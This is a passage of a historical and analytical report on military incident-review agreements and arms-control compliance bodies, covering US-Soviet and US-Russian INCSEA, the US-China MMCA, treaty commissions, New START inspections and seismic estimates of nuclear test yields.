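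On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 near Sakhalin Island. Soviet ships interfered with American and Japanese crews trying to recover the wreckage. Only this interference concerned the two navies, because an air accident inquiry dealt with the loss of the airliner. The Americans protested as the agreement prescribed. Foley, who by then commanded the Pacific Fleet, recalled telling the Soviets that if the agreement meant anything they should "cut it out", and they did. At the 1984 review Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth found the Soviets open about what had happened and eager to save the agreement.

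The 1985 review was delayed after a Soviet sentry in East Germany shot dead Major Arthur Nicholson, an American liaison officer. In the usual account, the Americans cut the hospitality again, the Soviets postponed their visit, and the two navies met later than planned. The killing had nothing to do with ships, so it was hardly evidence that the reviews were failing.

In February 1988 two Soviet frigates deliberately bumped the American warships Yorktown and Caron in the Black Sea. The American ships were sailing through waters that the Soviet Union claimed as its territorial sea, to challenge a Soviet rule that foreign warships needed permission to pass. The navies could not settle this at a review, because the dispute was over whether the ships had a right to be there. The governments settled it after several rounds of talks, in a joint statement at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in September 1989.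 The Soviet Union accepted in the statement that warships could pass peacefully through territorial waters without giving notice or asking permission.

### What has happened since Crimea

Russia took over the Soviet obligations, and the reviews continued after it seized Crimea in 2014. In the spring of 2016, Russian jets flew close to the American destroyer Donald Cook. The two navies met in Moscow that June and, according to TASS, discussed the conduct of ship and aircraft crews. The *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* confirms the date of that meeting, and the Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018) records another in Moscow in July 2018.

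The U.S. and Russian navies held their annual consultations under the Incidents at Sea (INCSEA) agreement in Washington in July 2019, skipped 2020 because of the pandemic, and resumed them in Moscow on 25 May 2021 (U.S. Navy, *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow*, 2021). Shortly before the 2021 meeting, the head of the U.S. Navy told a Russian reporter that he was open to updating the agreement (Kirsanov, *The US Navy is ready to discuss updating the agreement*, 2021).

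No review after the May 2021 meeting is publicly known. In March 2023, a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023) still listed that meeting as the most recent. The navies may have met since without announcing it, and the attachés may still pass on complaints. Neither government is known to have withdrawn from the agreement.

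In February 2026 the United States and Russia agreed to restore a direct link between their militaries that had been broken since the autumn of 2021, according to News.ru's *Военные США и России договорились о неожиданном шаге*, which cites the Associated Press and US European Command. The link lets commanders talk in an emergency, but it doesn't replace an annual discussion of incidents.

| Crisis | Ceremony | Meeting | Review of incidents |
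|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan and the Barents Sea, 1979–1980 | Cut back | Went ahead in May | Continued |
| Korean Air Lines 007, 1983 | Already spartan | Held in 1984 | Continued |
| Killing of Major Nicholson, 1985 | Cut back | Postponed | Resumed |
| Black Sea collisions, 1988 | No known change | No known break | Governments settled the legal dispute elsewhere |
| Crimea, 2014 | Little reported | Meetings on record in 2016, 2018, 2019 and 2021 | Continued |
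| Invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | No celebration expected for the 50th anniversary | None on record | No sign of it |

The reviews continued through the Cold War and for seven years after Crimea, but they appear to have stopped since. Cancelling the dinners did no harm, and holding the 1985 meeting late did very little harm, but five years without a known review would mean that a generation of ship captains has served without one.

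Russia has not given up on such reviews altogether. Officers from Norway, a NATO member, met Russian counterparts in Moscow in December 2025 to discuss their own 1990 agreement. Interfax's *Норвегия планирует до конца года провести переговоры с Россией* (2026) adds that the Norwegians planned another round for November or December 2026 and speak to Russia's Northern Fleet every week. The Russian embassy in Norway complained that these channels were not working at full strength and blamed NATO. In October 2026 Russia urged Denmark to sign a similar agreement, according to Kommersant's *Россия призвала Данию к соглашению о предотвращении военных инцидентов в Балтике* (2026). That offer may be mostly propaganda, but the Norwegian meetings suggest that the war in Ukraine does not by itself make a review impossible.

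### The looser agreement with China

The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) in January 1998. It mainly commits them to hold talks. Its first article gives the purpose of the talks as "promoting common understandings" about what each side's maritime and air forces do, and its second provides for a meeting every year, or more often if both sides agree. The parties are the two defence ministries, whereas the 1972 INCSEA agreement was between navies. Unlike INCSEA, the MMCA does not list forbidden manoeuvres. Some writers now propose it as a model for talks about AI.

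It faced a serious test a little over three years later, on 1 April 2001, when a Chinese F-8 fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane about seventy miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot ejected and was lost at sea. The damaged EP-3 landed at a military airfield on Hainan, where China held its crew for eleven days, until the American ambassador negotiated their release.

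The collision called for joint fact-finding because a man was dead, each government blamed the other's pilot, and China held the aircraft and its crew. But the MMCA gave neither side a right to a joint investigation, and China had strong reasons to examine a spy plane on its own. The two militaries discussed the collision at a special meeting in Guam in September and at a working group in Beijing in December, well after the crisis had ended, but never produced an agreed account of it.

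Much of the argument was about whether the plane should have been there. The United States held that it could gather intelligence in another country's exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from the coast where that country controls fishing and minerals. China considered the flights a threat to its security. Pedrozo, who advised on negotiating the MMCA and on investigations under it, complains that Chinese delegations kept using MMCA meetings to object to such operations and to American arms sales to Taiwan.

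He also reports that Chinese fighter pilots flew much more safely after 2001. The meetings may have helped, but so might the pilot's death or new orders from Beijing, and his article doesn't separate these causes. At sea, other vessels took up the harassment. In March 2009 two Chinese cargo ships, directed by government vessels, tried to snag the cable of the American surveillance ship Impeccable and then stopped in front of it, forcing it to make an emergency halt.

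Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed in 2013 to use the MMCA to make encounters safer, and their defence ministries signed rules of behaviour in November 2014. An annex added encounters between aircraft in September 2015, so Anthony and colleagues' statement that the rules leave these out is true only of the original text. The two countries now had standards by which officers could judge an incident, and could review them every year.

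### Twenty months without talks

Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. China responded with large military exercises and suspended the MMCA meetings and other contacts, including climate talks. That December the United States accused a Chinese fighter of flying dangerously close to an American surveillance aircraft near a joint Chinese and Russian exercise. Both governments could still comment publicly, but their officers had no scheduled meeting to review what the pilots had done.

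The meetings resumed in April 2024 and have taken place twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, which relays a South China Morning Post report. In Hawaii in November 2025, the two sides discussed "typical cases" of encounters between their ships and aircraft, according to a Chinese navy statement in The Straits Times' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says*. This discussion is the closest thing in the public record to an INCSEA review. The same statement criticised American freedom-of-navigation operations, in which US warships sail through waters to contest another state's claims over them.

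The US and Chinese militaries met in Hawaii again on 28 and 29 May 2026 and reviewed how well each side had followed the rules of behaviour. Global Times' *Chinese, US militaries hold candid, constructive exchanges on air and maritime safety* (2026) reported that China again objected to what it called close-in reconnaissance. The latest session ran from 18 to 20 November 2026 in Shanghai. Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026) says that the two sides reviewed the rules once more and agreed on an agenda for 2027. American officials said that the people who operate ships and aircraft discussed unsafe incidents. Neither side has published what it accepted or promised to change, so outsiders can't yet tell how useful the resumed meetings are.

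### Does a navy-to-navy deal keep politics out?

One common explanation for INCSEA's long run is that sailors talked to each other directly, away from politicians and the press. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement "a quiet success" in the title of a 1985 article, and partly credited the lack of publicity. Captain Edward Melanson, a former member of the American delegation whom Winkler quotes, thought the Soviet Navy also wanted to protect its direct dealings with the US Navy because they set it apart from the other Soviet services.

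Publicity makes a private review harder. In June 2021 journalists were on board a British destroyer when Russian aircraft and warships confronted it near Crimea. Britain and Russia had their own incidents agreement, but Anthony and colleagues point out that confidential talks would have required the journalists to stay silent about what they had seen.

But the events of 1980 fit the theory badly. The admirals were ready to postpone the review, and civilians at the Pentagon, who had been tempted to do the same, made sure it went ahead. Cifrino argued that the Americans would otherwise lose their best chance to complain, and perhaps the agreement as well, which had little to do with friendship between sailors. The navy-to-navy format has not changed, yet the reviews with Russia seem to have stopped. China's navy hosted the Shanghai talks, but that did not protect the MMCA in 2022. Sailors can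 keep a review civil, but they can't hold one if their governments forbid it.

### Does it help to agree on the law?

Pedrozo prefers another explanation. The United States and the Soviet Union both had fleets all over the world and wanted to sail and spy freely, so they could accept each other's presence and argue about how close was too close. China, by contrast, wants American surveillance near its coast to stop. If an American officer complains at a meeting that a Chinese pilot flew within a few metres of his plane, his Chinese counterpart can reply that the plane should not have been there.

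This explains a lot about the quality of the talks and why fixed distances are so contentious. Pedrozo fears that China would use them to push American ships and aircraft further and further out. But he admits that a country's view of the law can change, as the Soviet view of passage through territorial waters did in 1989. He thinks China's might too as its navy operates further from home.

Legal disagreement is a much weaker explanation for when meetings stop. China objected to American surveillance throughout the years it attended MMCA meetings, and it still objects now that it has returned. The Americans and Soviets openly disagreed about the Black Sea in 1988, but their incidents-at-sea agreement survived. Russia and the United States have no new dispute over the law of the sea that would explain the gap in meetings since 2021.

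### Suspension as a signal

To show anger, a government needs a gesture that the other side will notice and that can be reversed later. The United States used the dinners held alongside the review meetings for this purpose in 1980, while China used the meetings themselves in 2022.

The timing supports this reading. China suspended the MMCA over a politician's visit to Taiwan, with no collision or dangerous pass just before. Relations between the leaders had improved by the time the MMCA resumed, and China's navy now presents the talks as a way to carry out what Xi and Donald Trump have agreed. The Pentagon had also been pressing for more military contact, so the suspension was bound to hurt Washington. Some critics complain that either side can cancel the arrangement when politics changes, according to Nghiên cứu Biển Đông, a Vietnamese site on the South China Sea.

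The Soviets probably didn't do the same more often because they had more to lose. Their navy wanted protection from American harassment and valued the connection. China would like the surveillance flights to end, so it may not mind if they become riskier for the Americans, although its own pilots share the risk. The law is therefore part of the reason China loses little by sending the signal. This explanation rests on circumstantial evidence, since no Chinese official is on record as having made this calculation, but it fits the sequence of events better than either of the other explanations does alone.

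It also exposes a gap in the earlier noisy-monitoring example, where only an alarm could end cooperation. Suppose that an unrelated quarrel also ends it in 5% of rounds. The good inquiry that gave 100 rounds of cooperation on average would now give about 17, and even an inquiry that never made a mistake would average no more than 20, because clearing up incidents doesn't prevent breakdowns that have other causes. The example is harsher than the Chinese case, where the meetings resumed after twenty months, but rivals who quarrel often would still spend much of their time without a review.

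### The case against copying the Soviet model

After the Impeccable incident, several American and Australian officers and scholars, including McVadon, called for an INCSEA with China. Admiral Timothy Keating had said much the same in 2007, when he was about to take command of American forces in the Pacific. Admiral Gary Roughead, the head of the US Navy, disagreed. He told the Financial Times in 2011 that the two countries already had such an agreement, "called the rules of the road", meaning the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea.

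Pedrozo's article is the fullest statement of Roughead's side. Apart from the dispute over the law, he argues that:

- an INCSEA would treat China's navy as the equal of America's and win it prestige and a bigger budget;
- a Cold War agreement would cast the two countries as enemies;
- China had broken other agreements and would break this one;
- existing rules, including a regional code for unplanned encounters at sea, were enough;
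- most of the harassment came from coastguards, fishing boats and cargo ships, which a deal between navies would not cover.

Some of Pedrozo's argument is now out of date. In 2012 Pedrozo counted eleven American aircraft carriers and no Chinese ones. By 2023 Anthony and colleagues were citing predictions that China would have the world's second most capable navy within a decade, so China hardly needs an agreement with the United States for prestige. The worry about casting China as an enemy is also a little inconsistent with Pedrozo's own accusations of intimidation and broken promises. If China ignores rules, that is a reason to hold regular meetings where the United States can confront it with the evidence. Soviet captains engaged in harassment even though the international regulations bound them too, but Lehman found that it stopped after the Americans raised it in person.

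The point about civilian vessels is much stronger. No review between navies could have dealt properly with the Impeccable incident, because the Chinese warship at the scene kept back while cargo ships carried out the dangerous maneuvers. A government can use a fishing fleet to harass foreign ships without breaking any promise its navy has made. The US Coast Guard attended the Shanghai talks in 2026, which may be a start, but the reports of the meeting do not mention its Chinese counterpart.

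The United States eventually adopted much of the 1972 US-Soviet model with China anyway. The 2014 rules cover many of the same subjects as those of 1972, and the two militaries now review encounters twice a year, more often than the Americans and Soviets were required to. Better rules did not stop China from refusing to hold the talks in 2022 because of its dispute over Taiwan, however. Pedrozo had warned that China would use such talks in that dispute.

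## US–Soviet and US–Russian commissions on treaty compliance

On 26 May 1972, the day after the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements on nuclear arms. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles, and an interim agreement stopped both countries from starting to build new launchers for long-range land-based missiles. Neither allowed inspections. Each country watched the other with its national technical means, mainly satellites, and they set up a Standing Consultative Commission to discuss whatever looked suspicious. Later treaties had their own commissions, until New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

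The commissions' work was harder than reviewing a naval incident. When two ships nearly collide, both captains know it happened, but an analyst looking at a satellite picture of a half-finished building has to guess its purpose, which only the other side knows.

### From a satellite picture to an agreed statement

American negotiators expected arguments about compliance. They proposed a forum for them as early as the second week of the talks, according to a White House paper in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. The ABM Treaty (text reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) forbade each side to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. It also provided for a commission to consider questions of compliance, including "situations which may be considered ambiguous", where each side could volunteer information. Each country sent a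 commissioner, an executive officer and a delegation, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), and the commission could not impose sanctions.

In Washington, a compliance question started with the intelligence agencies. Analysts compared what they had seen with the wording of the agreement, and interagency groups recommended a response, according to a 1978 State Department account cited in *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a critic of the process. The covering memo of the CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document*, on the American positions for the commission's 29th session in 1985, describes several weeks of intense drafting and a result that was "thick and dense reading".

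The delegates then raised the matter in confidence. The other side could explain the activity, stop it, or both, and the two sides could write down a common understanding.

One dispute concerned air-defence radars. The treaty banned testing anti-aircraft equipment against strategic missiles, since a country could otherwise build a missile defence under another name. In 1975 the Americans asked why a radar from the Soviet SA-5 anti-aircraft system had been running during ballistic missile tests. The Soviets replied that they had used it for range safety and measurement, and the activity stopped soon afterwards. In November 1978 the commission adopted an agreed statement that, according to *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), prohibited running air-defence radars and ABM components together in tests at the same range.

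The Soviets probably found it easier to stop because nobody had to admit wrongdoing. But by 1985 the Americans suspected them of such testing again, though they admitted they had too little evidence for a full assessment.

### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward. A large radar deep inside the country could follow missiles as they flew overhead and guide interceptors towards them. Koch and colleagues explain that such radars took five to seven years to build and were too big to hide, so the Americans treated them as the best early sign of a forbidden nationwide defence.

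In the late 1970s the Soviet Union had a gap in its early-warning coverage. Former Soviet officials say planners first chose to build a radar at Norilsk, in the far north, which the treaty would have permitted. Building there on permafrost would have been difficult and expensive, so they moved the radar to near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, more than 700 km from the nearest border. These officials say the government knew this would break the treaty but expected Washington to dismiss it as a technicality.

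American intelligence found the radar in July 1983, a year or more after construction began. The United States took it to the commission later that year. The Soviet delegates answered that the radar was for tracking objects in space, a use the treaty did not restrict, and that nobody could judge compliance until it was switched on. (During the treaty negotiations the Americans had asked for the right to approve large radars for other purposes, and then for advance notice of them, and the Soviets had refused both.)

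The Soviet explanation that the radar was for tracking satellites was poor, because such a radar would point upwards and this one faced the horizon. *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) draws on an interview with a Soviet representative to the commission, who recalled that his side eventually had to concede there that the radar would be bad at tracking objects in space. The Soviet side still didn't concede a violation.

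Instead the Soviets made their own complaint about new American radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain. Podvig and Woolf think it had some technical merit. The Americans replied that they were only modernising radars that the treaty allowed them to keep. In October 1985 the Soviets offered to stop work near Krasnoyarsk if the Americans stopped at the other two sites, but the United States insisted that the Soviets demolish the Krasnoyarsk radar.

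American agencies all agreed that the radar was illegal but disagreed about how dangerous it was. The CIA concluded in 1986 that it was mainly for detecting and tracking missiles, and that it closed the last gap in Soviet warning coverage. Some Pentagon officials thought the site was ideal for directing a defence against incoming warheads. The accusation was also politically useful to Reagan. His planned missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative, was incompatible with the treaty, and a Soviet violation helped him answer the shield's opponents.

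The Soviets let three members of the US House of Representatives visit the site in 1987. The visitors concluded that the radar was badly suited both to tracking satellites and to directing a missile defence, and that it was probably meant for early warning. They agreed that its position and direction conflicted with the treaty, but thought construction had not yet gone far enough to count as a violation. Koch and colleagues object that the rule was meant to catch such radars long before anyone could use them, and they doubt that visits of this kind resolve much. But this visit weakened both the Soviet cover story that the radar was for tracking satellites and the Pentagon's most alarming theory, that it was for directing a missile defence.

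American officials tried again in 1988, at the treaty's third five-year review. The U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313* instructed the delegation to get Soviet agreement to dismantle the radar. The delegation failed, and the United States declared that it could not conclude any more strategic arms agreements while the radar stood. The next month Gorbachev offered to turn the site into an international centre for peaceful space research.

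In September 1989 Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar without conditions. A month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar was a "clear violation" and claimed that the leadership had needed four years to learn the truth. Koch and colleagues have good reason not to believe him, because Shevardnadze had co-signed a memorandum on how to handle the issue in November 1987. By February 1993 only five of the larger building's 19 storeys remained, and Russia had asked to turn them into a furniture factory.

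### Why Moscow gave way

The commission had failed to settle the matter in six years, so the obvious explanation is Gorbachev. He wanted arms treaties and lower military spending, and his government was opening other secret places, including a nuclear test site where American scientists helped measure an explosion.

But a new leader was not enough by himself, since Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 and defended the radar for four and a half years. By 1989 the Soviets had much more to lose by keeping it. The treaty abolishing intermediate-range missiles was in force, START (a treaty to cut long-range weapons) was well advanced, and American officials had reportedly warned that it would be hard to persuade the Senate to approve START if the radar was still there.

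Koch and colleagues give much of the credit to American persistence, but their account also shows that the United States sometimes wavered. In March 1987, Reagan declared that compliance with old agreements was an "essential prerequisite" for new ones, yet he signed a new one nine months later.

Podvig and Woolf treat the procedure as a secondary factor. Both governments agreed on the facts, even while they disagreed about whether those facts amounted to a violation. The treaty's wording helped, since any map showed that Krasnoyarsk was not on the edge of the Soviet Union. The discussions in the commission and the visit had left the Soviets without a plausible alternative explanation.

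The change of policy was still decisive. Both delegations understood the radar well, but without that change they could have kept meeting about it for years.

The commission outlived the dispute. It had also been useful to Moscow after Reagan announced in May 1986 that the United States no longer considered itself bound by the limits of SALT II, a 1979 treaty that both sides had been observing although the Senate never ratified it. The Soviets asked for a special session of the commission to find out what he meant, and it opened that July, according to United Press International's *Generals Lead Talks on Future of SALT Treaty* (1986). The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* reports that the commission was still meeting after the ABM Treaty review of October 1993, by then to work out which successor states the treaty bound.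 The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 for unrelated reasons.

### A red box and a secret file

Two later disputes about missiles show how much depends on what the governments want from a commission.

START, in force from 1994 to 2009, banned adding warheads to an existing type of missile. Russia's older multiple-warhead missiles were wearing out, and the only replacement in production, the Topol-M, carried one warhead. In 2007 Russia tested a Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. A new type was supposed to look different so that inspectors could tell it from the old one, but the RS-24 looked the same as the Topol-M. In START's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, the parties agreed that Russia would paint distinctive markings on the launcher and attach a red box to the front of the missile's container.

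Podvig and Woolf think both sides knew the RS-24 missile could count as a violation, and that Washington had decided not to pursue the issue. The missile let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads that it otherwise could not have, so it mattered far more militarily than an unfinished radar. In terms of the earlier noisy-monitoring example, the commission cleared a real violation because both players wanted it cleared.

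The second dispute ended the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in August 2019. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. American officials believed that Russia had tested a cruise missile, the 9M729, to a banned range from a fixed launcher and then deployed it on mobile ones. They raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly in 2014, but the treaty's Special Verification Commission held no formal meeting on it until late 2016. The United States named the missile in 2017 and described the alleged violation in November 2018. It shared its evidence with some NATO allies but never released it to Russia, which denied any violation.

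Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, conclude that governments should raise such concerns with a commission early and, if possible, in confidence, because public accusations become fixed positions. This is sensible, but the Krasnoyarsk case is evidence against overstating the value of secrecy. The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union within months, repeated the charge for years, and still got its way.

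The bigger difference was in the evidence. The Soviets could hardly dispute the location of such a large building. The case against the 9M729 depended on proving that two tests had involved the same missile, and presenting the proof would probably have shown Russia how American intelligence had tracked the tests. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between reassurance and exposure therefore applies to the accuser too. On-site inspections might have helped, but the INF Treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. Russia had also already expressed doubts about the treaty, so better evidence might only have made its denials more awkward.

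### Protection for treaties or for cheats?

Defenders of the Standing Consultative Commission used to claim that in every case the United States had raised, either the Soviet activity had stopped or further information had allayed American concern, according to a treaty history published by the Federation of American Scientists. The claim was no longer true once the Krasnoyarsk dispute had begun.

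Critics say the commission gave the Soviets a way to stall. Reagan sent Congress a report in December 1985 that alleged nine violations, and the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires* noted that eight had appeared in earlier reports. Over a year later, in the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan complained that after "extensive exchanges" in the commission and elsewhere the Soviet Union had still not corrected its conduct. The list is a slightly unfair measure of the commission, since the report also covered chemical and biological weapons, which were outside the commission's remit. But the Krasnoyarsk radar was within it, and that dispute dragged on for six years.

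In a study published by the National Institute for Public Policy, Koch and colleagues argue that Moscow built the Krasnoyarsk radar because it expected a mild response. They compared the case with Germany after the First World War, Iraq and North Korea. Krasnoyarsk was the only one of the four in which the violator gave way peacefully. They also quote the strategist Colin Gray's paradox that arms control works only between states that don't need it.

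If the United States had abandoned the ABM Treaty in 1984, the Soviets could have finished the Krasnoyarsk radar legally and built more like it. The United States lost very little by staying, because the radar never went into service, and in the meantime the two countries agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles. Podvig and Woolf add that the treaties left enough margin for either side to respond to a violation before it became dangerous.

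This defence works only if a violation takes longer to complete than the dispute over it takes to settle. A radar that takes five years to build easily meets that condition, but many violations would not. The RS-24 also supports the critics' case better than Krasnoyarsk does, because the commission helped make the RS-24 violation permanent.

### New START loses its inspectors

New START entered into force in February 2011 and capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It allowed each country 18 inspections a year, ten at operational bases and eight at places such as storage sites and test ranges. At a missile base, inspectors picked a missile and counted its warheads, which were covered to hide their design.

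The two countries carried out 328 inspections in all. Each side was allowed 18 a year, which comes to 324 for both over nine years, so neither can have left many unused. They also exchanged full data on their forces twice a year and sent each other more than 25,000 notifications as missiles and bombers moved or changed status. They took questions to a Bilateral Consultative Commission, which normally met twice a year in private. Koch and colleagues note that the Obama administration kept certifying Russian compliance while reporting that some questions were still under discussion.

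Both sides stopped inspections in spring 2020 because of the pandemic, and inspections had not resumed when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. That August, while the United States was trying to restart them, Russia withdrew its sites from inspection, saying that Western sanctions kept its inspectors from travelling on equal terms. It then called off a November commission meeting in Cairo where the two sides were going to discuss the problem. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty and blamed American support for Ukraine.

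The pandemic made it easier for Russia to block inspections. Inspectors were already out of the country, so Russia only had to refuse to let them back in, which was less dramatic than expelling them. The commission that was supposed to deal with the refusal was also unavailable, because it could not meet without Russia.

| Exchange | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Inspections | Stopped in spring 2020 and never resumed |
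| Meetings of the commission | Last held in October 2021 |
| Data and notifications under New START | Russia stopped in February 2023, the United States later that year |
| Limits on warheads and launchers | Expired with the treaty on 5 February 2026 |
| Notices of missile launches, under a 1988 agreement | Apparently continuing |
| Notices of major bomber exercises, under a 1989 agreement | Still in force |

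For nearly three years, the two countries continued to exchange data and notifications without inspections to check them. The inspections and the commission both failed the test of persistence set out earlier. Better procedures would hardly have saved them, because the dispute was about a war rather than anything the inspectors had found.

### The launch notices that lasted

The arrangements in the last two rows of the table are much simpler. Under the 1988 agreement, each country gives the other at least 24 hours' notice before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. Staff at a Nuclear Risk Reduction Centre in each capital pass on the notices. The agreement has only six short articles and no expiry date.

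Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, found no reported disruption to the launch notification agreement since it took effect. Russia says it kept sending notices after it stopped implementing New START, and in November 2024 it warned the United States before firing its Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. For the months since New START expired, their evidence is mainly that neither government has accused the other of failing to notify. This evidence is thin because the records are confidential, but a missed notice of a long-range launch would be hard to keep secret.

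A more ambitious plan, for a joint early-warning center, was never carried out. In 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile attack. Three years later Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to share early-warning information, and in June 2000 their governments signed a memorandum for a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Sixteen Americans and nineteen Russians would have staffed it round the clock, with 62 more Russians in support. They would have exchanged data on launches their countries' warning systems detected, starting with American and Russian long-range missiles and later adding shorter-range missiles and other countries' launches.

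The centre never opened. Talks on implementing the memorandum stalled in 2001, when George W. Bush took office and made missile defence a priority. The two sides also argued about funding, liability and taxes. Russia refused to carry out a related agreement on wider launch notices as long as the United States was advancing its missile defence plans in Europe. Negotiators tried again under Obama but gave up after the INF dispute.

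Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements last and that broad, intrusive ones tend to fail. The two cases fit this pattern. A country about to test a missile wants its rival to know it is only a test, so it gains from each notice it sends. Sending a notice also takes almost no effort and reveals little about the country's warning systems. The centre, by contrast, needed a building, a budget and a tax agreement before it could do anything, and its founders had tied it to a dispute over missile defence that they couldn't settle.

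But the notices do much less, because one country only announces its own launch and the two sides examine nothing together. The centre would have put officers from both sides in the same room to compare what their systems had picked up, which is what was needed in the 1995 scare. A notice had not prevented that scare, because Norway told Russia about the launch weeks in advance but the message never reached the officers watching the radar.

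### No commission to go to

The presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals or managing the risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that the statement also gave no timetable and that Putin said it set no ambitious goals. Xi Jinping proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three governments to communicate in a crisis, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*.

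Donald Trump wants a new treaty that includes China. The Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains that China is reluctant because it has a little over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000. Washington broke off its strategic stability talks with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine. China and the United States last held a formal meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to follow it up because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.

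The United States alleges that China has resumed nuclear testing. The two countries have no standing commission to take up the charge, so during 2026 their officials discussed it quietly on the sidelines of other meetings.

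## Joint measurement of nuclear tests, 1986–1990

For most of the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of testing nuclear weapons larger than a treaty allowed. The dispute was largely about how to estimate the size of an explosion from seismograms. In 1988 each government let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear explosions at the test site, so that both could check their methods.

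Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. From 1976 it limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not approve it until 1990, but both governments said they were observing it. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) gives a detailed account of the dispute. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that favoured a complete test ban, and he and van der Vink openly criticise the Reagan administration.

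### How a legal test could look illegal

To estimate the size of a distant explosion, seismologists measure its P waves, the first to arrive, at many stations and average the results into a magnitude. They then convert the magnitude into a yield, using a formula fitted to explosions of known size. The American formula came from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. In the *Executive Summary* (1988) of its report on seismic monitoring, the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, explained why applying this formula to Soviet tests was a problem. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy, while the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan is cold and solid, so the same bomb produces a stronger signal there.

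A formula from Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, shows how much this matters. For the main Soviet site, with m as the magnitude and Y as the yield in kilotons,

m = 4.483 + 0.787 log Y.

Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, estimated that an explosion of the same yield would have a magnitude 0.351 lower in Nevada. This makes the Nevada formula m = 4.132 + 0.787 log Y, where m is the magnitude and Y is the yield.

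Suppose the Soviet Union sets off a perfectly legal bomb of 100 kilotons. Its magnitude is 4.483 + 0.787 × 2, or 6.057. An analyst who puts that magnitude into the Nevada formula gets

log Y = (6.057 − 4.132) / 0.787 = 2.446, so Y is about 279 kilotons.

| True yield | Estimate with no correction | Estimate with half the correction | Estimate with the full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kt | 140 kt | 84 kt | 50 kt |
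| 100 kt | 279 kt | 167 kt | 100 kt |
| 150 kt | 419 kt | 251 kt | 150 kt |

In 1977 scientists advising the US Air Force agreed unanimously that the formula needed correcting, but they recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, so as not to underestimate Soviet tests. The United States used roughly this half correction. On Sykes's figures, it would make every Soviet test above about 90 kilotons look like a violation. The government's formula was secret, so the table shows the size of the effect, not the estimates officials saw.

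The Americans had known about the problem since the 1960s. In 1965 they exploded an 80-kiloton device called Longshot in Alaska, where the rock also transmits signals well, and the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons. Even so, the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had used the correction to explain away Soviet tests that seemed to be around 300 kilotons. But on Sykes's figures, a legal test of 107 kilotons would seem that large without a correction for geology. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) likewise blamed the neglect of geology for false claims of Soviet cheating.

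Even with a perfect correction, some random error remains. In the usual description of American methods, 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon witness told Congress this meant that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might really be as large as 300. That was possible but very unlikely, since at most one 300-kiloton test in 40 would produce an estimate that low. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the limit, as did about the same number of American tests when analysts measured them the same way.

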